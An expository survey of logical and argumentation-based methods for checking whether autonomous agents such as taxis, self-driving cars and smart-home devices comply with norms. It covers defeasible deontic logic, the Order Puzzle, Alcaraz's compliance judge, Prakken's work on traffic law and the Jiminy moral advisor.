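Suppose an on-duty taxi is on a road with a parking spot nearby. Rule r1 supports O(¬stop) and applies because the taxi is on the road. The only rule for the opposite, r2, also applies, so the proof needs a rule for O(¬stop) that is superior to r2. Rule r3 applies and is superior to r2, so O(¬stop) holds, and the taxi commits a violation if it stops. Rule r1 does not have to defeat r2 itself, because any applicable superior rule for the same conclusion is enough.

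Without the parking spot, r3 does not apply and nothing defeats r2, so the prover cannot derive O(¬stop). It cannot derive O(stop) either, because r2 is only a defeater, so the taxi may stop or drive on.

The Jones example produces no contradiction here. His duties become ⇒ O(g), g ⇒ O(t) and ¬g ⇒ O(¬t), and ¬g is a fact. The second rule does not apply because Jones does not go, so the conclusions are O(g), which he has violated, and O(¬t), which he can still fulfil. But if the designer writes the second rule as O(g) ⇒ O(t), it depends on Jones's duty to go instead of his going, so it applies too. It then conflicts with the third rule, and unless one of the two is superior, neither O(t) nor O(¬t) follows. The designer still has to choose between the two kinds of detachment, but now does so for each rule.

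Governatori and Rotolo extended the logic with compensation chains, which use the symbol ⊗. The rule borrowed ⇒ O(return_on_time ⊗ pay_fine) obliges a borrower to return a library book on time. A borrower who fails to do so must pay a fine, and paying it compensates for the failure. A chain can have further links, such as losing one's library card if the fine goes unpaid. Neufeld describes behaviour as weakly compliant if, for every obligation it breaks, it fulfils a duty that the breach has triggered. A late borrower who pays the fine and an inland owner with a white fence are both weakly compliant, so this test does not distinguish compensation from damage control.

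The proof procedure resembles grounded semantics, in which an argument needs a defence against every attack, but the two can disagree when the facts are in dispute. Suppose there is no parking spot nearby. The dispatch log indicates that the taxi is on duty, its switched-off meter indicates that it is not, and neither has priority. In defeasible deontic logic, neither claim about duty is provable, so the condition of r2 fails, the exception does not apply and O(¬stop) holds. In an argumentation framework, the log and the meter attack each other, the meter attacks the exception, and the exception attacks the norm. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension contains none of them and leaves the norm undecided.

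A supervisor built on the first method would report a violation, while Alcaraz's, which treats an undecided norm as rejected, would not. Under the first method, whoever claims an exception effectively has to prove it. This is common in law but harsh if the only evidence comes from a faulty sensor. Governatori and colleagues showed in 2004 that a variant of defeasible logic, in which doubt about a fact spreads to whatever depends on it, does correspond to grounded semantics.

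Neufeld cites a proof that all the conclusions of a theory can be computed in time proportional to its size, which is the number of rules plus the number of distinct atomic statements. SPINdle, an open-source prover, handles thousands of rules in less than three seconds and up to 10,000 rules in under 50 MB of memory. The prover saves time by working on the rules directly instead of listing the arguments. A chain of 20 conclusions with two alternative rules for each has 40 rules, but these combine into more than a million arguments for the last conclusion.

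### Reasons and priorities

The philosopher John Horty develops a similar system from a theory of reasons. He treats a reason as the premise of a default, which works like a defeasible rule, and some defaults have priority over others. In one of his examples, from table manners, the default to eat asparagus with your fingers if you are served it has priority over the default not to eat with your fingers.

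Horty uses the term "scenario" for a set of defaults that an agent might act on. A default is triggered in a scenario if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the scenario's defaults. It is conflicted if the scenario implies the opposite of its conclusion, and defeated if a triggered default of higher priority supports the opposite. It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. An acceptable scenario contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it.

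When there is asparagus on the plate, the scenario containing only the asparagus default passes this test. The scenario containing only the ban on fingers fails, because the asparagus default is triggered and defeats the ban. If the two defaults had equal priority, both scenarios would pass. Horty then allows two readings of "ought", one requiring support from every acceptable scenario, as in sceptical acceptance, and the other from at least one, as in credulous acceptance.

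Input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats norms as neither true nor false. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory in situation a. The logic takes facts as input and produces obligations as output, and its variants differ in which further steps they allow, such as reasoning by cases or deontic detachment. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) points out that the input is not automatically part of the output. In the cottage example, the input "there is a fence" and the pair (fence, white) produce the output that the fence ought to be white. If the input were also included in the output, the existing fence would be obligatory.

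### Three officers and a window

Giving every norm a priority is not enough to settle every conflict, as shown by the Order Puzzle, which Horty devised and Liao and colleagues analyse. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three superior officers. The Captain wants the heating on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, wants the window shut in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, wants the window open whenever the heating is on.

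Liao and colleagues compare three established procedures:

| Procedure | Method | O'Reilly's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Keep applying the highest-ranked order whose condition is met and which causes no conflict | Heating on, window shut |
| Reduction | Guess the outcome, treat every order it triggers as unconditional, and check that the ranking yields the same outcome | Heating on, window open |
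| Optimization | Go down the ranks, keep each order that is consistent with those already kept, then apply the kept orders | Window shut |

Greedy starts with the Major's order to shut the window, because the Colonel's order does not apply until the heating is on. It then follows the Captain's order to turn on the heating. The Colonel's order to open the window now applies, but it has no effect because the window has already been set to shut, even though the Colonel has the highest rank.

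Reduction tests a proposed outcome by applying the orders as if that outcome already held. With the heating on, all three orders apply, and the Colonel's order overrides the Major's, so the window should be open. An outcome with the heating on and the window shut therefore fails the test.

Optimization keeps the Colonel's order and then the Major's, which are compatible as long as the heating is off. It discards the Captain's order, which would turn the heating on and make the other two conflict. O'Reilly therefore has no obligation to turn the heating on.

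Horty's theory agrees with Reduction here. To support this answer, Horty imagines a court martial that excuses disobeying an officer only if obeying would have meant disobeying someone of equal or higher rank. With the heating on, O'Reilly can excuse an open window but not a shut one. However, this test does not rule out Optimization. If O'Reilly leaves the heating off and the window shut, he disobeys only the Captain, and he can plead that turning on the heating would have forced him to disobey the Major or the Colonel.

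To reproduce these results in argumentation, Liao and colleagues turn chains of orders into arguments. One argument uses the Captain's and Colonel's orders, ranked 1 and 3, to conclude that the window should be open. The other uses the Major's order, ranked 2, to conclude that it should be shut. The arguments attack each other, and which attack succeeds depends on how an argument's strength is calculated from the ranks of its orders. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines the two usual methods of calculating strength in structured argumentation. The last-link principle compares only the final defeasible rules, so the argument for opening the window wins because the Colonel's order outranks the Major's. The weakest-link principle considers every defeasible rule and uncertain premise, so the argument for shutting the window wins because the Major's order outranks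 the Captain's.

Liao and colleagues prove that when no two norms have the same priority, under stable semantics, the weakest-link principle always gives the same obligations as Greedy, and the last-link principle always gives the same obligations as Reduction. Getting the same obligations as Optimization requires the weakest-link principle plus some extra attacks. In the puzzle, the argument for shutting the window must also defeat the argument for turning on the heating.

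The weakest-link result depends on whether the comparison includes norms that both arguments share. Suppose that, whenever the heating is on, the Major instead wants the window open and the Colonel wants it shut. Both arguments about the window now start from the Captain's order, so comparing their weakest orders would give a tie at 1. Liao and colleagues exclude shared norms from the comparison, so the Colonel's order prevails, as it does under Greedy. Optimization again drops the Captain's order, which this time leaves O'Reilly with no obligations.

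Reduction has a different problem, which is that it can give several answers or none. Suppose the Captain wants the heating on in winter and the Major wants it off. The Colonel wants the window open if the heating is on, and a General wants the heating on if the window is open. There are two acceptable outcomes: the heating is off, or the heating is on and the window is open. In the second, the General's order outranks the Major's, but it applies only because the window is open, which depends on the heating being on. An agent could reach this second outcome by creating the conditions for the order it prefers.

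Liao and colleagues do not claim that any one procedure is right. The best choice probably depends on what the priorities measure. The weakest link makes sense for the reliability of evidence, because a conclusion drawn from a poor camera image remains doubtful however good the later inferences are. If the priorities measure authority, the last link seems better, since a Colonel's order is just as binding when a Captain brought about the situation it covers. A supervisor that combines both kinds of priority in one ranking will get some cases wrong.

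### Dropping norms in advance

All these methods keep the conflicting norms and work out which ones prevail in a given situation. The alternative is to decide before deployment which norms the agent should have. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, argues that the agent then does not have to reason about norms while it runs, so it can use its resources for its own tasks.

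Joyce represents each norm as a node in a graph and links any two norms that conflict. An algorithm then colours the nodes so that no two linked nodes share a colour, so norms of the same colour are compatible. It scores each colour and keeps only the norms of the best one. The score can favour newer norms, norms from a higher authority or more specific norms. The kept norms always form an admissible set because Joyce treats every conflict as a mutual attack, so each norm defends itself.

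A second version also keeps every other norm that does not conflict with those already chosen. Joyce defines a preferred extension as the admissible set with the most members, and proves that this version gives a complete extension but not always a preferred one. Under Dung's definition, which only requires that no larger admissible set contain it, the result is always preferred.

Joyce tested the method on sets of 16 norms with random conflicts. The method kept more norms than an earlier one that resolves conflicts at random. The second version kept even more when the scores favoured important norms. The total score did not rise, however, so the extra norms lost about as many of their conflicts as they won. When every norm conflicted with every other, only one of the 16 remained.

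Dropping a norm entirely goes too far if the conflict is only occasional. In one of Joyce's examples, a shop worker must answer the phone immediately and must also serve customers at the till between 10:00 and 11:00. The two duties clash only if the phone rings during that hour, but dropping the phone duty would leave calls unanswered all day. Dropping a norm would also cause problems for the taxi, which could never pick up a passenger from the road without the exception and could stop anywhere without the prohibition.

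Joyce's more advanced algorithms therefore curtail norms instead of dropping them. A curtailed norm stops applying when the stronger norm applies and the agent can follow the stronger one. For instance, "work from 09:00 to 17:00" becomes "work from 09:00 to 12:00 and from 13:00 to 17:00" to make room for lunch. The algorithms' worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of norms, but the designer has to run them only once.

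Joyce describes curtailment as another form of contrary-to-duty obligation, but the lunch break is an exception to a duty, because a worker who eats at 12:30 has violated nothing and has nothing to put right. The cottage regulations need both exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. If the rule about white paint curtailed the ban on fences, a white fence inland would be legal.

Settling conflicts in advance gives a regulator a fixed list to inspect before the agent is in use. This works well for timetables, where the designer can foresee every overlap. For traffic rules, it saves little computation because a defeasible prover runs quickly, and a dropped norm will be missing when the taxi reaches a street where no other norm applies.

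## From a situation to a verdict on compliance

A designer who keeps all the norms needs a supervisor that can work out which ones bind in each situation. Alcaraz calls this supervisor the judge. It checks one regulative norm at a time, returns −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and adds up the results.

Besides the regulative norms, the judge needs a model of each stakeholder, which Alcaraz calls an avatar. An avatar contains the stakeholder's constitutive norms, the attacks it recognises between arguments, and a record of which constitutive norms matter for which regulative norm. The judge then takes these steps:

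1. It turns the raw state, such as the car's speed, the time and the camera images, into a set of facts like "stopped" and "in a city".
2. It applies each avatar's constitutive norms to the facts. This produces arguments, or further facts that may trigger more constitutive norms. The regulative norm also becomes an argument, provided that its condition is among the facts.
3. It keeps the arguments that each avatar considers relevant to the norm under discussion.
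4. It merges the avatars' arguments and attacks into one graph.
5. It computes an extension of the graph, normally the grounded one.
6. It reports a violation if the agent's behaviour does not match the norm and the norm's own argument is in the extension.

Alcaraz advises against long chains of constitutive norms in step 2. Step 1 should instead supply enough facts for a single constitutive norm to produce each argument. This keeps the avatars simple but makes the verdict depend more on step 1.

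A prohibition F(p|q) is active if q is among the facts and non-active otherwise. An active norm is defeated if an exception to it stands. The agent is non-compliant with an active prohibition if p is among the facts, and with an active obligation O(p|q) if p is missing from them. Non-compliance is a violation unless the norm is defeated. A taxi that makes 30 permitted pick-ups on the road therefore has 30 cases of non-compliance in Alcaraz's sense but none in the usual sense, which equates non-compliance with violation.

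### The taxi's stop, one fact at a time

In Alcaraz's example, it is 16:23, and a taxi whose shift runs from 8:00 to 19:00 has stopped on a city road at a customer's request. A car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces, and the police's avatar counts this as parking nearby.

The company's avatar argues against applying the speed limit because there is hardly any traffic, but the police's avatar allows no exceptions in cities, so the limit still applies. The taxi is not moving, so it complies and the result is 0.

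Let N be the ban on stopping, T the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, and P the argument that there is parking nearby. T attacks N, and P attacks T. Nothing attacks P, so P enters the grounded extension first. P defends N against T, so N enters next, and the extension is {P, N}. Because N is in the extension and the taxi has stopped, the judge returns −1.

Changing the facts gives the results below. D is the argument that the taxi is off duty, and H is the argument that the road is high-speed. Both attack T.

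| Situation | Grounded extension | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| As described | P, N | Violation |
| A private car instead of a taxi | P, N | Violation |
| The taxi's shift has ended | D, P, N | Violation |
| The taxi is driving at 30 kph | P, N | The norm binds and the taxi complies |
| The taxi has stopped inside the car park | P | The norm is not active |
| Nine free spaces instead of ten | T | Non-compliance, but the norm is defeated |
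| Nine free spaces, and the shift has ended | D, N | Violation |
| Nine free spaces, and the road is a highway | H, N | Violation |

If the judge mistakes a private car for a taxi in the original scene, the verdict stays the same because the parking argument removes the taxi exception. But miscounting the free spaces by one can change the verdict from a violation to a permitted stop.

A single rule would give the same verdicts as this graph: stopping on the road is a violation unless the vehicle is an on-duty taxi on an ordinary road with no parking nearby. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) recommends producing such rules automatically when the car does not reason about the law. The designer first writes the law faithfully, with its priorities and exceptions, and a program compiles it into rules that list all their exceptions. This lets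 the designer link each driving behaviour to a particular rule.

Prakken also expects cars to need less argumentation than lawyers do, because a car has no opponent and most of its cases are routine. That seems right for the taxi rule as it stands, although the graph is easier to maintain than a compiled rule. Argumentation is more useful when the stakeholders contest each other's exceptions.

### When the graph leaves the norm undecided

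If the company objects that taxi customers should not have to walk to a car park, its avatar adds an attack from T to P. T and P then attack each other, and T still attacks N. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and N is undecided.

The judge then checks which avatars consider each of the two arguments relevant. If an avatar that considers P relevant outranks every avatar that considers T relevant, the judge deletes the attack from T to P and computes the extension again. If the police rank above the company, the result is {P, N}, which means a violation. If the company ranks above the police, the judge instead deletes the attack from P to T, the result is {T}, and the taxi may stop.

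Sometimes the ranking cannot break the tie, either because the two avatars are unranked or because the highest-ranked avatar holds both arguments. The judge then treats N as rejected and returns 0.

The company therefore gets the same verdict from an unbroken tie as from being ranked first. Because a tie is enough, a stakeholder who wants to escape a norm has a reason to add counterattacks, even weak ones. The judge also outputs 0 both when the exception wins and when neither side does, so the operator can't tell these cases apart. Logging "undecided" separately would at least let the operator see where the stakeholders still need to agree.

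### Before the act and after it

Alcaraz's judge assesses the state that results from an action, so its avatars can leave out probabilities. A supervisor that screens actions before they are taken may need arguments about risk, for example that an action is very likely to harm nobody.

But if the judge evaluates the outcome, its verdict can depend on luck. Suppose the car park has nine free spaces when the taxi starts to brake, and another car leaves just before the taxi stops. The stop was permitted when the taxi chose it, but the judge now counts ten free spaces and returns −1.

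Something similar happened in Neufeld's tests with a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat frightened ghosts. Ghosts become frightened when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, and Pac-Man once ate a pellet and ran into a ghost at the same moment. The supervisor had no reason to forbid the move beforehand, because the ghost was not yet frightened.

It seems fairer to assign blame based on what the agent could have known beforehand than on the outcome. The outcome is more useful for training, because an agent that repeats a choice many times needs to learn how often it ends badly.

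Neither kind of check covers enough future steps on its own. Neufeld describes a car on a road that leads to private land the car may not enter. If the supervisor intervenes only at the boundary, the car has to turn back and find another route. Suppose the road is also a one-way street where stopping is banned. The car was allowed to turn into it, but at the boundary it would trespass by driving on, break the one-way rule by reversing and break the stopping ban by waiting.

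A supervisor that checks actions beforehand approves the turn, after which no lawful action is left. The judge also misses the problem at first, returning 0 for the turn and reporting a violation only at the next step. The car can connect the violation with the turn only by adding up verdicts over time, as a learning agent does when it estimates future violations.

Alcaraz points out that an immediate violation is sometimes preferable because it prevents a worse one later. Crossing a solid line to stay out of the one-way street might be an example. A supervisor that removes every unlawful action as it comes up would rule out such a choice.

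Judging the outcome also works better for duties that arise from a violation. Suppose a taxi ought to keep moving and, if it does not, ought to stop at the kerb instead of in the middle of the lane. Neufeld's method checks whether each action is forbidden in the state before the agent acts. The taxi is still moving then, so the duty to stop at the kerb does not apply yet.

Adding the chosen action to the facts does not solve the problem, as Neufeld acknowledges. The method includes strict rules that allow the agent only one action at a time. If the taxi is obliged to keep moving, these rules forbid both ways of stopping, and the agent receives the same punishment for either. Alcaraz's judge evaluates the taxi after it has stopped, so it can count one violation at the kerb and two in the middle of the lane.

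### Vague terms

All these verdicts depend on the facts from the first step being correct. Alcaraz suggests producing those facts with simple formulas, small functions (to count nearby cars, for instance) or, with more computation, a classifier or language model that interprets images and text.

Even a simple formula can contain an error. Under Alcaraz's sample formula, a car is speeding when its speed is greater than or equal to the limit. A taxi doing exactly 50 kph in a 50 kph zone would be speeding, although Alcaraz treats that speed as lawful elsewhere in the example.

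Many legal terms have no obvious formula. Prakken searched Dutch traffic law for them and found fewer than in other areas of law, because drivers need precise rules to coordinate. Still, drivers must keep right "as much as possible", may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. A more general article forbids endangering or impeding traffic. It covers behaviour that no specific rule mentions and overrides the specific rules when following them would be dangerous.

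Prakken illustrates the problem with a self-driving Google car that police in California stopped for driving too slowly. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety, and it was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Although it obeyed the speed limit, Prakken thinks it would have broken the Dutch ban on impeding traffic.

The judge would need a constitutive norm specifying when slow driving counts as impeding traffic. Neufeld gives an example for a rule that allows right turns at a red light if it is safe, where moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. Neufeld presents this as one of possibly many conditions, and others are clearly needed, since this one would not count a car passing a child at 1.2 metres as unsafe.

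Prakken concludes that logics with exceptions and priorities can represent the structure of traffic law. They cannot deal with open texture, the uncertainty about how legal terms apply to new cases, or recognise when a new exception is needed. Software that reasons from past court decisions is unlikely to fill the gap, because the relevant Dutch decisions are too few and too inconsistent.

Changes outside traffic law can also create new cases. In 2022, after the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, a pregnant driver in Texas contested a ticket for using a carpool lane, arguing that her unborn child counted as a passenger. *The challenge of open-texture in law* compares open texture to a lever on which several forces act, including the words of the law and the resources that people use to challenge their definitions. A constitutive norm fixes one meaning of a term, so someone has to revise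 the norm when that meaning shifts.

Prakken proposes that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, develop standards for how self-driving cars should behave. A car can then comply with a rule containing a vague term by following a policy that satisfies the rule, without needing the term's full meaning. For example, a car that always leaves three metres when passing a cyclist may never need to know exactly where "unsafe" begins. Such a standard is less helpful to a judge, who must still decide whether a car that left only two metres violated the rule. That cannot be settled by a standard for what is sufficient.

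Others have been more optimistic about logic. In Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), Bhuiyan and colleagues translate the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, into defeasible deontic logic, and present this as a way to resolve vague terms as well as exceptions. But people carry out all four steps of the method, from picking out the terms to writing the rules. The logic can apply a definition of "can safely overtake" once someone supplies one, which is compatible with Prakken's conclusion.

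*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) also builds on Prakken's analysis. It keeps the rules separate from the car's decision making so that any autonomous vehicle could consult them, but the vehicle still has to describe its situation in the rules' terms.

### Certain violations, certain compliance and the gap between

Westhofen and colleagues offer a more practical response in the same volume as Bhuiyan's paper. Working with a car manufacturer and a law firm, they formalised the German traffic rules for highway driving and wrote each rule in two versions. One detects only behaviour that certainly complies with the rule, and the other only behaviour that certainly violates it.

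The main example is the rule that a vehicle must "generally" stay far enough behind the one in front to be able to stop if that vehicle brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or starting off after waiting in traffic, but nobody can list them all. The version of the rule for certain compliance exempts only vehicles in a convoy, while the version for certain violations applies only to vehicles outside a convoy that are moving faster than 10 metres per second.

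Suppose a car is too close to the one in front. If both are in a convoy, the car certainly complies. If it is travelling outside a convoy at 20 metres per second, it certainly violates the rule. At 8 metres per second outside a convoy, neither version gives a positive result, so the case remains open.

Westhofen and colleagues identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them, 62% completely. The other 38% depended on terms that they could define only partly or not at all. Fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms had this problem, and about half of those were vague legal concepts.

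Alcaraz's judge can return only −1 or 0, so it has no output for an open case. Returning 0 may teach a car in training to tailgate at 8 metres per second, while returning −1 may make it as overcautious as Google's. After an accident, there is time to pass open cases to a human, which is a better option.

### Wrong and missing facts

A term can be clear to a lawyer and still hard for a car to apply. Dutch drivers, for example, must give way to people who move with difficulty and must not cut through funeral processions. According to a 2014 report that Prakken cites, Google's car detected pedestrians as column-shaped blurs, so it could not have recognised a police officer waving at traffic to stop.

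Better cameras solve only part of this problem, because engineers and lawyers may use the same word for different things. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of an engineer who trains a car to recognise vehicles using only images of wheeled ones, while the lawyer's definition does not require wheels. The car might then behave unlawfully near rail vehicles, even though everyone agreed on the rule. A shared word has to refer to the same things for the lawyer and the system, which Westhofen and colleagues call the congruence problem.

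Missing facts can push the verdict in either direction. In Alcaraz's example, the argument that there is parking nearby requires positive evidence of a car park with free spaces. If the parking data fail, that argument cannot be made, so the taxi exception stands and the judge reports no violation. The argument that the taxi is off duty, however, applies whenever the judge cannot establish that the taxi is in service. If the shift data fail, the judge treats the taxi as off duty and rejects its exception. A designer who writes one condition positively and the other negatively therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, who bears the risk of a broken sensor.

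The first step also discards uncertainty, because each fact is either in the set or not. For an on-duty taxi on an ordinary road, a violation depends on four facts: the taxi has stopped, it is on the road, there is a car park within 40 metres, and the car park has at least ten free spaces. If each fact is 95% certain and the errors are independent, the violation is about 81% certain (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), yet the judge returns the same −1 as it would if all four were certain.

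With graphs this small, the judge could run all 16 combinations of the four facts and add up the probabilities of those that lead to a violation. The operator could then require more certainty for a fine than for a training signal.

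## When stakeholders disagree about what the agent should do

Stakeholders can agree on every fact and still want the agent to do different things. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a supervisor for such cases, called Jiminy after Pinocchio's conscience. It represents each stakeholder by a separate normative system, turns the norms into arguments and computes which arguments can be accepted together. The stakeholders need not share a moral theory, because Jiminy uses only the norms they supply.

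The example is a family home with cameras and an air-quality system. It detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders have supplied these norms:

- **Family:** A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly. If a child behaves badly, alert the parents, and once they know, do not alert the police. The child adds that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
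- **Manufacturer:** Do good to customers and obey the law. Do not report customers to the police unless the law requires it.
- **Law:** A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally. If there is illegal behaviour, alert the police.

These norms and the house's observations produce five arguments. Arguments based on norms carry the values those norms promote, while D and E concern only the facts and whether a norm applies.

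| Argument | Source | Claim | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Do not alert the police, because the parents will deal with it | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | Alert the police, because the smoking is illegal | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not alert the police, because customers deserve privacy | Good to customers, privacy |
| D | Child | The smoking is medical, so the rule that makes it illegal does not apply | None |
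| E | Background knowledge | The smoking is recreational, because an observation rules out a medical purpose | None |

A and B attack each other because they recommend opposite actions, and so do B and C. D undercuts B, and E attacks D.

Nothing attacks E, and E attacks D, so every preferred extension contains E and none contains D. The set {B, E} is admissible because B attacks both of its remaining attackers, A and C, and adding either would create a conflict. The set {A, C, E} is also admissible because A and C each attack B and do not attack each other. These two sets are the preferred extensions. The house calls the police in the first but not in the second. The grounded extension is just {E}, which establishes that the smoking is recreational but gives the house no advice on what to do.

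C's attack on B is questionable, since the manufacturer's own norm exempts legally required reports. Removing the attack would change nothing here, because A also attacks B and so defends C. But if the parents had supplied no argument, removing it would make {B, E} the only preferred extension.

### Choosing between the two positions

To choose between the extensions, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of the values: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health. {B, E} promotes legality and health, while {A, C, E} promotes every value except legality. Comparing these sets of values requires a further principle, and *Building Jiminy Cricket* considers two.

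Under the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. {B, E} is at least as good as {A, C, E} because it contains legality, which outranks every other value. The reverse is not true, since {A, C, E} contains no value that ranks as high as legality. The principle therefore selects {B, E}, and the house calls the police.

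Under the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if the second contains some value that nothing in the first ranks below. Health is in both sets and ranks last, so each set is at least as good as the other and they tie.

With a single ranking like this one, the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle compares only the lowest. Despite its name, the democratic principle ignores how many values each set promotes, so it makes no difference that {A, C, E} promotes five and {B, E} only two. If legality and responsibility swapped places in the ranking, the police would not be involved.

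### Reading an explanation off the graph

An explanation starts with the argument for the chosen action. Here, the house observed a child smoking marijuana, which counts as illegal behaviour, and under the law the police should be alerted to illegal behaviour. The explanation then states that {B, E} ranks highest under the democratic principle. Finally, it explains why B's attackers fail. A and C fail because B attacks them, and D fails because E attacks it.

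People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The child can ask why the medical excuse failed, learn that the house had evidence of recreational use, and then dispute that evidence.

The parents get a worse answer if they ask why the house did not leave the matter to them, because the explanation is circular. Their argument was rejected because B was accepted, and B was accepted partly because their argument was rejected. Since the two arguments attack each other, the same reasoning would explain the opposite decision equally well. The ranking of legality above responsibility settled the matter, so the explanation has to include that ranking, and preferably who chose it.

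Liao and colleagues see such explanations as a way to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They note that a formal proof of how the system behaves may be accessible to a regulator but explains little to ordinary people.

### Values that block attacks

Jiminy's 2019 version uses values only at the end, to choose between extensions. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, whose approach it adapts, instead uses values to determine which attacks succeed. Each argument promotes one value, and an audience is characterised by how it ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so it succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

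For example, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another opposes this because they think enterprise should be rewarded. The first can accept that enterprise deserves a reward, but not at the expense of equality. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Some conclusions hold no matter how the audience ranks the values. Bench-Capon shows this with a standard case from moral philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of her insulin. The question is whether Hal owes Carla anything.

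| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a: Hal may use other people's property to save his life | Life | d, f |
| b: Hal must compensate Carla for what he took | Property | a, e |
| c: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | b |
| d: Even starvation is no defence against a charge of theft | Property | c |
| e: Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | Life | a |
| f: Nobody should save their own life by endangering another's | Life | c |

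If life ranks above property, b's attack on e fails, so e stands and defeats a. With a defeated, d and f stand, and f defeats c. Since c was the only argument against b, b stands too.

If property ranks above life, c's attack on b fails, so b stands and defeats a and e, while d and f stand as before. Hal must compensate Carla under either ranking. Bench-Capon calls arguments like b objectively acceptable.

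This changes if Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin, so that argument e no longer applies. An audience that puts life first then accepts a and c, and Hal owes nothing. An audience that puts property first still accepts b, d and f. With this change in the facts, whether Hal owes compensation depends on which value the audience puts first.

A designer could use this test to find out which decisions need a ranking. Suppose A in the smart home promotes autonomy, B legality and C privacy. The house calls the police only if legality ranks above both autonomy and privacy, so the stakeholders need to agree on a ranking. But in Bench-Capon's approach, factual arguments promote no value and can defeat any other argument. If the house had no evidence against the medical excuse, D would defeat B under every ranking, and nobody would have to decide how important legality is.

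### Three steps towards agreement

In *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), Jiminy tries up to three ways of resolving a dilemma, in order, and can stop as soon as one works. It doesn't use a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders, because the stakeholders may never agree on one.

Their example is a smart speaker that records its users and has found signs of a danger to many lives. The law requires the speaker to obey it and requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR. The household wants its privacy protected but also wants grave dangers reported to the authorities. The manufacturer, which is registered in Norway, wants the speaker to collect data without permission when there is such a danger. It also supplies the constitutive norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

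Taken separately, the stakeholders' positions are to comply with the law, protect privacy and collect data. The household's norm about reporting dangers drops out at this stage, because its privacy argument defeats it. In the authors' coding of the conflicts, each of the three remaining positions is incompatible with the other two. Jiminy then changes the graph as follows:

| Step | Change to the graph | Recommendations in the preferred extensions |
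|---|---|---|
| Relate the arguments | Adds attacks between different stakeholders' arguments | Collect data and report the danger; or protect privacy |
| Combine the normative systems | Adds arguments that use several stakeholders' norms, along with their attacks | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger; or collect data and report the danger; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
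| Apply context-dependent priorities | Removes some attacks and adds or reverses others | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger |

After the first step, the argument for complying with the law is in neither extension, because the argument for collecting data attacks it and the paper lists no attack in return.

The second step allows a chain of reasoning that no stakeholder could produce alone. The manufacturer's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. The new argument and the one for collecting data attack each other, which worsens the dilemma by increasing the number of extensions from two to three.

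The second step succeeds in a variant of the example where the law replaces its GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy. According to *The Jiminy Advisor*, this permission defeats both the privacy argument and the argument for collecting data, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the danger. It is puzzling that the data-collection argument is defeated, since permission to leave privacy unprotected seems compatible with collecting data. Without that defeat, the speaker should collect data without permission under the only preferred extension, so whoever lists the conflicts can affect the outcome as much as whoever writes the norms.

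In the third step, Jiminy applies its own norms about which stakeholder takes priority. The law outranks the manufacturer whenever the device collects data. It also outranks the household if there may be a critical danger, but if there is none, the household outranks the law. In the example there is a danger, so nothing can defeat the argument for complying with the law, which defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. Privacy was the only obstacle to reporting the danger, so the household's second norm now stands. Under the same rules, the speaker would protect privacy and comply with the GDPR if it had found no danger.

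Stakeholders may also disagree about whether there is a danger. In Jiminy, a stakeholder cannot gain priority just by asserting the facts that would justify it. The argument for those facts must first survive counterarguments without that priority.

All of this requires the stakeholders to identify sensitive situations in advance, so they could arguably settle the dilemmas in advance too. An extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor* replies that stakeholders can change during an agent's lifetime. Keeping their normative systems separate makes it possible to add or remove one later and to trace which stakeholder supported which decision. Alcaraz adopted the separation for this flexibility.

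### Argument instead of a vote

Both versions of Jiminy reject majority rule. Suppose the stakeholders in the smart home voted instead, having agreed that the house should call the police if the smoking is illegal and the house ought to report illegal behaviour:

| Stakeholder | Is the smoking illegal? | Should the house report illegal behaviour? | Call the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
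| Manufacturer | Yes | No | No |
| Family | No, it is medical | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

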